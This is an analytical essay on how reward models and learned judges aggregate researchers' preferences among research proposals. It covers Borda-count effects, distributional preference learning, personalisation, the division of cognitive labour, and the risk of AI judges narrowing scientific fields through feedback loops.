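A reward model that gives each proposal a single score always ranks proposals consistently, so it must sacrifice some other desirable property when it combines the preferences of people with different aims. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats each of the others. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but that the model doesn't see, such as who made each choice. The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often and that the data are unlimited.

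The winner under this rule can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose 60 researchers rank three proposals A, B, C, and another 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Proposal | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most researchers rank A first, so it beats each rival head to head, but B has the highest average. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores imply that 58% of researchers prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. A policy trained on these scores would learn to propose B.

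B wins only because C is in the data. Without C, the model would learn that A is better. The rule therefore breaks Arrow's third condition, and whoever supplies the options can change the result without changing anybody's opinion. A language model could do this by accident if it wrote several slightly weaker versions of B, each adding to B's easy wins.

B may still be a sensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 researchers put A last. A laboratory might reasonably prefer a project that nobody dislikes to one that most people love but many would reject. But choosing between A and B this way means choosing between two ideas of fairness, and an engineer who fits a standard reward model makes that choice, perhaps without noticing.

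The Borda count also does not measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, but for the other users, knowing about it could determine whether they can afford college. Because each comparison records only which answer somebody preferred, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Similarly, if 80 researchers would each gain one unit from a general tool and 20 would each gain ten from a specialised one, the specialised tool has the higher average benefit (2 against 0.8) but loses the vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons like these, however many there are. They add that giving extra weight to people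 with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Pooling people's judgments recovers the right ranking if their departures from the average opinion are independent and equally variable for every option. Careless mistakes roughly meet these conditions, but disagreements between a camp that prefers broad projects and one that prefers deep projects do not.

People who know how the rule works also have a reason to lie about their rankings. In the example, A's supporters could pretend to rank B last. B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%. Nobody has reported this kind of voting in the projects described here, but people would be more tempted to do it if the labels determined who got money or computing time.

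Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the model to estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. An option gets a wide range if it often loses to weak rivals and often beats strong ones. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies, some judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. In one version of the model, differences between the replies themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on only the helpfulness data, and 77% after training on only the harmlessness data. After training on both, with nothing to mark which was which, the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected that the labels mixed different aims.

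A wide range of scores for a research proposal could show that people disagree about it, but not who is on each side. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the ranges cautiously, scoring each reply near the bottom of its range. A laboratory that did the same with proposals would reject the contested projects that Kuhn wanted some scientists to pursue. It could instead set aside part of its budget for them.

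### Does a personal reward escape the crowd?

Training a separate reward for each researcher avoids the vote, but it doesn't necessarily remove other people's preferences. Fan and colleagues tested how much their system's pooled starting model matters. They kept the researchers, the 15 comparisons from each person and the method of adapting to them the same, and changed only the starting model:

| Pooled starting model | Score after personalisation |
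|---|---|
| Auto-J, a general-purpose judge | 0.583 |
| The citation judge from Tong and colleagues | 0.644 |
| MLR-Judge, which applies a rubric to research proposals | 0.667 |
| Fan and colleagues' own | 0.693 |

The best starting model beat the worst by about eight of the 70 test choices, while personalising the best one gained about one more. After 15 comparisons, a person's "personal" reward still depends heavily on the starting model. In Fan and colleagues' system, the starting preferences for researchers' rewards came from a panel of AI models rather than from other researchers.

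The crowd's influence lasts when a system starts from the crowd's weights and then learns from one researcher's comparisons. Suppose it counts the starting weights as 30 comparisons. If the crowd gives novelty a weight of 1 and the researcher gives it 0.1, the system's estimate will be about 0.7 after 15 comparisons and 0.25 after 150.

The score measures how well the system predicts the researcher's own choices, however, so a high score doesn't mean that the crowd has overridden the researcher. The best starting model may have been the one closest to what these researchers already thought. Starting with a crowd that has the wrong taste may also be worse than starting without one. When Fan and colleagues began with random weights and an unrevised rubric, the system scored 0.670 after personalisation, slightly above MLR-Judge and well above Auto-J. With so few test choices, even the larger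 gap could be partly luck.

Personal feedback also helped more when the starting point was weaker. With a smaller underlying model, the score was 0.538 before any comparisons, 0.535 after five, 0.580 after ten and 0.613 after fifteen. More comparisons might have raised it further, although it did not rise steadily.

Gu and colleagues rely less on a crowd. They start each person's judge from a general language model and train it on 2,000 of that person's ratings. At a minute each, the ratings would take more than 33 hours, so few researchers are likely to provide them. The starting model also has its own preferences. The ratings capture a person's taste at one time, and Gu and colleagues leave changes in taste to future work.

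Gu and colleagues' experiments with AI raters suggest that small differences in taste can grow during training. They trained one judge on ratings from Gemini 3.7 Flash and another on ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5. In predicting either rater's preferences, the two judges' accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other. But after a policy was trained against each judge, each rater preferred the ideas from its own judge's policy in 19 of 30 comparisons. If both raters had chosen at random, they would have picked their own policies at least this often (38 of 60 combined) only about 3% of the time.

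### Spreading a field's effort

A reward can suit every researcher who uses it and still be bad for the field, because the value of a project depends partly on how many other people are doing it. Kitcher made this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose 100 researchers could each work on either of two approaches to a problem. The better approach has a 60% chance of success and the other has a 30% chance, provided each has at least 50 people working on it. Adding more people doesn't change these chances. The field then has a 60% chance of solving the problem if everyone chooses the better approach, but a 72% chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) if they split evenly and the approaches succeed or fail independently.

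If 100 researchers followed a judge that scores each proposal separately, they would all choose the more promising approach. Kitcher pointed out that the desire for credit can divide researchers between approaches better, because a researcher may prefer a less promising approach with fewer rivals. Training a policy only on the judge's scores would not reproduce this effect unless its designers lowered the reward for crowded topics.

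Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) explains why a community may also need to keep disagreeing for a while. In 1954, a large study found no bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and turned out to be right. In Zollman's simulations, scientists use whichever method looks better and share their results. If everybody sees every result, a run of unlucky results can make the whole community abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities that share less, or whose members are more stubborn, learn more slowly but are more often right in the end. Communities with both traits do badly because they take too long to agree.

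Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) found that sharing less helps only when the problem is hard, for example when there are few scientists, little data and only a small difference between the methods. Choosing research directions could easily be such a problem, though nobody has shown that it is. If it is, it would be risky for a whole field to use one judge, because everybody would get the same opinion.

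*IdeaTaste* gives some idea of how hard it is to get AI agents to propose different research from one another. It measured how much of each proposal, including the problem, approach and research plan, differed from similar proposals by other agents. Published human papers scored between 84% and 88% across four areas of computer science. Agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored between 13% and 19% when they could choose freely. Telling them which topics were popular and how crowded each was didn't help (10% to 17%). Assigning each agent a topic and letting it see earlier agents' proposals raised the score to between 52% and 63%.

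But variety alone isn't enough. Across more than 90,000 proposals from six models, the agents' ideas matched later human papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. When experts reviewed a sample without knowing the source, they gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. This suggests most of the unusual proposals were weak rather than overlooked, though the experts may share their field's blind spots, so a few could still be good.

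### Has AI already narrowed research?

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues tested whether AI use narrows the range of topics scientists study. They examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences and used a language model to identify 310,957 that used AI. They then placed every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how wide an area random samples covered.

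Samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, and the same was true in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were following up on the same popular result without building on each other's work. The concentration was greatest where data were plentiful, and a topic's popularity and funding priority explained almost none of it.

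These results are only indirect evidence about learned judges. Most of the papers used older tools, such as image classifiers, to analyse data, and none used AI to choose the questions. The study compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it can't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect. Scientists may simply use AI where there are enough data for it to work.

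But researchers had good reason to follow the trend. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Individual AI papers also received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers. A judge trained on citations could learn to prefer AI papers, and a policy trained against that judge would then propose more work of that kind. Tong and colleagues pair papers from the same narrow subject area, which reduces this problem but can't remove it if AI papers are cited more within each area.

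### When predictions make themselves true

A judge trained on past citations could also change future ones. If researchers follow its recommendations, more people will work on the topics it favours, and they will cite each other. The next judge will learn from those citations.

Even a mild preference can add up. Suppose a field divides its work equally between two topics of equal merit. Each new project is chosen from two random proposals, and when they are on different topics, the judge picks the first topic 60% of the time. That topic's share of new work will be 55% after one round. If each round's proposals reflect the previous round's mix, its share will rise to 60% after two rounds and 74% after five. This assumes that everybody follows the judge and that the judge's preference never gets stronger, though retraining it on the new citations would probably strengthen that preference.

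The judge would seem to be getting better. It would predict more citations for papers on the first topic, and they would get them, partly because its scores had led people to work on that topic. Testing the judge on new papers would normally show whether it had memorised its training data, but wouldn't reveal this problem. A funding agency could detect it by hiding the judge's scores for a random half of its proposals and checking whether high-scoring projects do equally well in both halves.

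Nobody has observed this loop yet. The papers Tong and colleagues used date from 2025 or earlier, before researchers could have followed their judge's advice, so the judge's accuracy can't result from its own influence. Anyone who trains a successor on papers from a field that has used such a judge won't be able to rule out that influence.
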